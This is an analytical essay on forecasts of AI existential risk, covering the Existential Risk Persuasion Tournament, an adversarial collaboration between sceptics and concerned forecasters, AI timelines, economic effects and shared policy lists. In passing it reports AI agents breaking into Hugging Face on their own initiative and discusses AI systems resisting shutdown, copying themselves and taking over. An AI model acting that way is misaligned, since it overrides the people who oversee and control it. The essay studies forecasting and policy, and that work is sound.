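The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, including AI researchers and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people for being right, which is little use when the question is whether humanity will survive the century. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had noted a few months earlier that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones. The organisers therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, to give participants a reason to share their best arguments.

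Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of structured argument, "neither side materially moved the other's views". The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Specialists were also more pessimistic about the other extinction risks, but the gap was by far the widest for AI.

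By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%.

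The rest of the scores give little reason to think the specialists are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. On climate technology the specialists did worse. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists seem to have expected more of new technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

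The scores weaken the case of sceptics who gave a low risk estimate because they expected AI to improve slowly, but they don't affect the case of those who did so because it is very hard to kill everyone on Earth.

### Eight weeks and 22 people

Readers of the first results proposed many explanations for the lack of movement. Some thought the superforecasters had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion that also covered a dozen other subjects was too little time to absorb them. Others suspected that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

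The follow-up was meant to address both complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for the evidence that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

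The sceptics and the concerned group argued on a private forum during April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The sceptics were given extra reading on AI risk and had three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on it. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

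They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
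| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but much of that had little to do with the other side's arguments. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political reaction as a reason. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, the largest change in the project, partly because a coordinated slowdown seemed more likely. In terms of the formula, p fell because these three now expected a better response from governments.

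The sceptics changed their forecasts by tiny amounts, some up and some down. Their mean fell while their median rose. One raised a forecast just to correct a typo, and another doubled theirs because most of the others had given higher numbers.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was that the participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. The evidence is mostly against this. In a final survey, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants think alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that competition makes developers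 careless, and that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off (instrumental convergence).

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. The sceptics could repeat most of the reasons for worry but may have missed the assumption underlying them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow for something like this when they say there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise an argument.

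### How much an answer is worth

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree more once they know what has happened. To test this, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

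For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk estimate they would hold if it were. The researchers could then calculate the estimate after a no, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. By the same rule, someone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. One sceptic realised this during a call, after saying there was a 50% chance that their forecast would change in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. That suggested the forecast was too low, so the sceptic raised it tenfold.

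Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 25%, as they should (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%).

How useful is that question? The measure they use, called value of information, depends on the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so it is better to have given the truth a high probability. If someone moves from an old estimate b to a better-informed estimate a, the improvement they can expect in their score is

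D(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(yes)·D(estimate after yes, estimate now) + P(no)·D(estimate after no, estimate now)

With logarithms to base 10, the yes in the example is worth 0.0536 and the no is worth 0.0025. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these average about 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the question provides about 5% of that value.

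That example matches the median concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question did a little better, at nearly 10% of the crystal ball, but the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove. A person whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. No question about the next few years could have been expected to make the median sceptic worried.

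### The best shared crux

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is a pair's current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. The pair should expect to move closer together if this value is positive and further apart if it is negative. The disagreement between two estimates a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), where each term is what one person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right.

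METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The best question for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. This was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

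The median pair had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

- If METR finds the abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. The gap widens to about 30 points.
- If METR does not find them, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. The gap narrows to about 19 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. If the two possible outcomes are weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about one percentage point narrower than the current one. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement falls by 5.35%. This was the strongest shared crux that the 22 people could find in two months.

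The crux also moves Blake and Yael in the same direction, whereas people usually expect a crux to make two sides meet in the middle. They get closer only if nothing alarming turns up and Yael becomes a little less worried. The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave METR only a 1% chance of finding them.

The wording may also cause problems in 2030. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found it confusing. The reader also thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, about as hard as a task that needs a team of engineers.

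The answers to some questions would probably push the two sides further apart. The strongest example was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own risk estimates. This was the most informative near-term question for the concerned group but completely uninformative to the median sceptic. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried, so each side was looking to people who already thought as it did.

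### What has happened to the cruxes since

In this selection of questions, the most newsworthy ones mattered little. Each figure is the median for its group, so the numbers in a row can come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Risk estimate if yes / if no: concerned | Risk estimate if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
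| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Developers disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
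| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Countries enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

The answer to the mathematics question is almost certainly yes, because AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list, in November 2026. Both groups had thought a yes by 2030 unlikely, the concerned group more so. Yet by their own account, it should hardly change anyone's mind about extinction. The sceptics' doubts were about whether AI would become dangerous, not whether it would become very capable.

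The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more relevant to what the sceptics did doubt, because the researchers listed hacking on an AI's own initiative as a form of power-seeking. But the shutdown question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system because of such behaviour, and a temporary halt to some training may not count. The METR question requires showing that a model can copy itself and resist being switched off, which breaking into a company's computers does not show. Even a clear yes to the shutdown question would have moved the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.2%.

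The two groups had very different expectations of what the government would do about testing, but they agreed that it made no difference to the risk. The dispute was therefore not a crux, even though it was large, factual and easy to settle. The White House accord is voluntary, so the sceptics' forecast looks better so far, with about three years left.

If countries enforced a six-month pause, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 9%, less than half the figure without a pause. This drop is an unreliable estimate of f, the share of the risk that extra time would remove, because most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what came next. Countries that could agree to a pause would probably also be taking other precautions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the pause itself.

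All these figures are people's predictions about their own future opinions, and there are good reasons to distrust them. The concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of political news. Answers given after ten minutes could also be very different from those given after an hour. The researchers asked what would happen to the risk if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% after ten minutes, up from their starting estimate, but 17% after an hour, which was below it. Some reasoned that a disaster would frighten people into acting, and LEAP's forecasters reasoned the same way three years later.

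With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of most questions was also largely due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues drew new samples from the same answers, only a few questions reliably stayed near the top.

### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups differed about the long run, but their long-run expectations were closer together than their headline estimates. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

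At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%.

The two groups disagreed about timing. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, with a median of 35%, and only 1% after 2200. The sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100 and 20% after 2200. The organisers also asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the sceptics said it would never happen.

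The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly everything by 2100, but not to take over for another 350 years. They explained the gap by arguing that the last few per cent of tasks could be the important ones, as they have been with self-driving cars, and that power over the physical world needs robots as well as intelligence. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI and then not use it widely, because it cost too much or society decided against it. The concerned group put that chance at 4%.

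The agreement has limits. A thousand-year forecast is close to guesswork, as many participants on both sides said, and almost anyone's estimates will converge if the category of bad outcomes is wide enough. On the narrower question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two sides' medians were still 32% and 1%.

One sceptic thought that even this difference shouldn't matter to governments. They argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Other sceptics also objected to the idea that they were not worried, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

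The sceptic's remark is true only of some policies. In Ana's earlier calculation, a slowdown has an even chance of holding and halves the risk if it does. If the risk is 25%, an attempt would remove 6.25 percentage points of risk and add half a point, so it is easily worthwhile for her. If the risk is 1%, the same attempt would remove a quarter of a point and still add half a point, so it would make a catastrophe more likely. The remark holds for measures that add almost no risk and cost little compared with the loss they might prevent. Better testing and research on verification are plausible examples, and an international ban is a much less plausible one.

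### Where the burden of proof lies

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for a very long time. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe out humanity or that humanity will keep living comfortably alongside something much more intelligent.

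A concerned participant under the alias Teshi called the two habits of thought "default-success" and "default-failure". If five independent things all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has an even chance of doing so, the risk is about 3%. If five independent things all have to go right for humanity to survive, again with even chances, the risk is about 97%. Two people could therefore agree on how uncertain each step is and still reach opposite estimates, because they disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special.

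Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. On the Forecasting Research Institute's forum page, one reader pointed out that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it could be special pleading. Another reader thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while the other side can point to the past.

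A third reader accepted that but still sided with the sceptics, because long arguments about the future have usually been wrong. This reader thought that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it. The reader also suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

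This argument has some merit, but the tournament scores weaken it. The forecasters with good records gave lower odds than the specialists to the AI progress that occurred, probably in part because they tend to expect slow change. Their records also come mainly from questions about politics and world events that were settled within about two years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

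### What argument can and cannot do

Small changes of mind are fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described some shift and 24% described none. Isch and colleagues called the remaining 41% or so "complicated". Several of these scholars said they had learned when each theory holds, without either side winning.

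Opposing scholars in those adversarial collaborations usually designed a study together, ran it and looked at the results. The 22 people who argued about AI could only do the first part, because most of the results will not arrive until 2030. They spent two months exchanging reasons with hardly any new evidence, and much of the movement in their estimates came from the news. The study appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with its subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

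The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, and such people are probably among the hardest to persuade. Less committed people may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the March 2026 study of the audience at Harvard, found that public engagement shifted estimates, mainly among people who knew less about the subject.

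That fits with the earlier results better than it might seem to, because an argument gives people new information the first time they hear it but not the fiftieth. But this audience had chosen to attend, and a change in either direction doesn't show that people have moved closer to the truth.

Public debates do not always have much effect either. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and that share fell by only a few percentage points. Under the rules, this swing made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

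## How soon powerful AI is expected, and what that changes

The two sides in the 2023 debate gave median dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future. A government that believed the later date could reasonably leave the problem to its successors, while one that believed the earlier date would have less than twenty years to deal with it. Some forecasters now expect a decisive step in 2027.

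Timelines affect most of the quantities in the formula for when a slowdown is worthwhile, although they aren't in the formula themselves. If the danger is further off, governments have longer to build a slowdown that would hold, which raises s. Safety researchers also have longer to work, which may lower p even without a slowdown. And everyone can see more evidence before choosing.

### Policies that come too late

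A policy that takes years to prepare helps only if it is in effect before the danger arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, sees a more than 50% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts the chance at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from late November (Patel, 2026).

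A treaty that took effect at the start of 2029 would have an 80% chance of being in time on Erdil's numbers, and less than 50% on Kokotajlo's. Ana, the imaginary supporter of a slowdown, expected a gain of 2.5 and a loss of 1.5, for a net benefit of 1. If a slowdown that comes too late has no effect, good or bad, the treaty is worth 0.8 to her on Erdil's timelines and under 0.5 on Kokotajlo's, so she should want it either way. But suppose companies could adopt a weaker measure, worth 0.6, within weeks, and campaigners had enough influence to win only one of the two. Ana should then prefer the treaty on Erdil's timelines and the weaker measure on Kokotajlo's, although the danger is the same size in both cases.

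Some people call for emergency measures because they expect powerful AI soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, ordinary legislation may come too late, and proof of the danger may arrive only after a takeover, so it makes sense to pause first and work out the details during the pause.

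The expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon can also be a reason not to campaign for government action. If a law takes two years and a treaty takes longer, governments will not act in time, and campaigning for them to do so wastes the months that are left. It would be better to press companies for steps they can take at once, such as admitting outside evaluators, tightening security and moving computing power to safety research. The first of Amodei's three steps towards pacing is something a company can do at once, but the third, an understanding with authoritarian governments, is not. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast governments can move in an emergency.

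Emergency measures also need to be timed correctly. If governments halted AI development in 2027 and the feared systems were still ten years away, it would be much harder to win support for a second halt. A speaker on Patel's podcast has a related worry: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Waiting looks better if powerful AI is far off. Regulators can learn from real accidents and write rules for particular products, as they have for cars and medicines, and they risk less by waiting until they understand the technology. Alignment researchers also get more time, as some respondents to the summit survey seem to have assumed.

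But long timelines also make slow policies more worthwhile. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate is no use if the danger comes in 2030, but it could be decisive if the danger comes in 2050. Someone who expects powerful AI to take a long time therefore has more reason than Kokotajlo to start building international institutions, even though they feel less urgency.

If powerful AI arrives in 2030, people who were preparing for 2050 may also have no chance to correct their mistake, whereas people who prepare for 2030 and see it arrive in 2050 will only have paid for preparation they didn't yet need. This is a strong argument for precautions that cost little to maintain, such as a government office that can evaluate models, but a much weaker one for a twenty-year ban.

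Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. He considers a plan bad if it relies on having more time than that, or if it relies on the events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

### What the forecasts are

LEAP's panel gave its AGI forecasts in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI system met two conditions:

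- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

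The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The chance by 2039 is about 20%. Multiplying medians like this is a bit rough, but it gives a fair idea of what the typical expert believes, which is that AGI is probably decades away but has a one-in-five chance of arriving within about thirteen years. That chance is enough to justify some preparation now.

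The panel's AGI dates can't be compared with an earlier forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated only one question from mid-2025, about how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average hardly changed. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

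The gap between experts' and superforecasters' AGI forecasts is now small compared with each group's own uncertainty. Their median dates are three years apart, while the middle half of the experts' probability spans 26 years. The public's forecasts are further from both groups', at least on the nearer-term question of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert.

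| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

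The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected slower progress. This may be because they learned from their mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead typically took 6 to 18 months.

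That record is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it covers only a year and a half of progress on things people could measure. The case for long timelines mostly depends on what happens afterwards, when AI has to do whole jobs reliably and cheaply.

Forecasts can also differ because they refer to different events. Mowshowitz points out that a timeline might refer to the first system with some ability, its effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. LEAP's definition requires a product on sale at a reasonable price. A company could secretly automate its own research years before that, and the secret system is what matters if the main fear is loss of control.

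### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Two people can also agree on when AI will arrive and disagree about what it will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two disagreements in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

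Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The average economist gave rapid progress 14%, moderate 47% and slow 39%. Respondents then forecast the American economy, both overall and under each scenario.

The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median growth forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%, and the forecast share of adults in the labour force fell from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but growth was faster than 3.5% after the Second World War. The economists usually explained their low growth forecasts by saying that businesses take decades to adopt a major technology, as they did with electricity.

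The paper separates disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect the economy. For example, two economists could both expect growth of 2% without rapid AI progress and 6% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 4% and 2.4%, and the gap comes entirely from their views about AI. Two others could both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but disagree about its economic effect. If one thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 3% and the other 9%, their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 4.1%.

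Real forecasters do both and are unsure of their own answers as well. Karger and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled them, and split the variance of the result. For an outcome Y and a scenario S, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the variance that remains once the scenario is known, averaged over the scenarios. The second is the variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Each term then divides into a part due to individual forecasters' uncertainty and a part due to disagreement between them. For the economists, the four parts were:

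| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

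Disagreement about how AI would affect the economy contributes about fifty times as much to the variance in forecasts of 2030 economic growth as disagreement about AI progress does. Learning whether progress will be rapid would remove only about 5% of that variance on average.

The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of slow progress ranged from 17% to 60%. This adds little to their total disagreement about growth because most of them expect fairly similar growth in every scenario. It would add much more if they expected rapid progress to double or triple growth.

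The method also has two weaknesses. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about the economy. This probably matters little for growth, since the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart in 2030. The more serious weakness, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two people may imagine rather different systems when they read the description of rapid progress.

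The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and hardly at all about economics. Both claims could be true of different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme expectations in the industry. An economist and the head of an AI company may well disagree about how capable AI will become, while two economists disagree about what businesses will do with it.

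The result also doesn't carry over to existential catastrophe. LEAP's median expert thought the risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, so disagreement about the speed of AI could easily explain much of the disagreement about the risk.

### Economic policies and beliefs about progress

Karger and colleagues also asked about six economic policies, none of them a safety measure, and found that support varied considerably between groups. Most people in every group favoured retraining for displaced workers, including about 72% of economists. Only 14% of economists wanted a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, and 37% of economists supported a universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public.

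Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without mentioning any scenario, so the answers cannot show whether economists would want different policies if AI advanced quickly. Other results suggest indirectly that forecasts may have only a limited effect on which policies people support. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', yet the public was about four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other policies, but supported it least. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but 62% supported it.

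Several economists among the respondents doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid AI progress, and many respondents thought such progress would make governments more likely to adopt the larger programmes eventually. So timelines may affect whether a policy is adequate and when it becomes politically possible more than whether people like it.

### Two forecasts and a joint list

In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells a detailed story in which AI's impact over the next decade exceeds that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, much as electricity and the internet did.

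Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what limits the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think highly capable AI will have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time however clever the system is. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that limit and the claim that people will take a long time to adopt advanced AI once it exists.

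In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Much of their agreement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when it will exist.

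Of the eleven agreed points, six concern policy:

- Alignment is unsolved, so people should fund research on it and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
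- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret burst of rapid AI self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Most of these measures make sense on either forecast because little is lost if the forecast is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, but they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself, so watching for self-improvement is an easy way for them to test it. People who agree that a measure is good can still disagree about whether it is enough. A government that takes three years to hire and train experts loses little if strong AGI is decades away, but if AI automates AI research in 2027, those experts won't be ready in time to monitor it.

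Some recommendations do depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to help contain a misaligned system, while *AI 2027* argues that those will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment far more urgent. The two sides also disagree about whether to prepare for dangers that are still speculative or distant. The joint list contains no pause and no limit on the growth of capabilities. A legal limit on that growth would give up benefits for little extra safety if the real world already holds AI to a gradual pace, but it could be the most important policy if AI research is about to automate itself.

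The authors of *AI 2027* have revised their forecasts several times, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones. By the time of the joint statement, Eli Lifland's median for strong AGI had moved from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began the move back. Kokotajlo's forecasts show the whole sequence, though not always for the same milestone:

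| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 (median) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median), previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

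In August, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From those estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

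This is important evidence, but a lot depends on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Others have moved in the same direction, but not as far. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

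The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Someone who expects governments to do so should expect powerful AI later than the forecasts predict, and a successful slowdown would not prove the forecasters wrong.

The revisions show the risk of tying policy to the latest median forecast. A government that had followed the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have relaxed its policies in late 2025 and adopted emergency measures a year later. It would do better to decide in advance which observations should trigger which measures, such as a confirmed estimate that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research.

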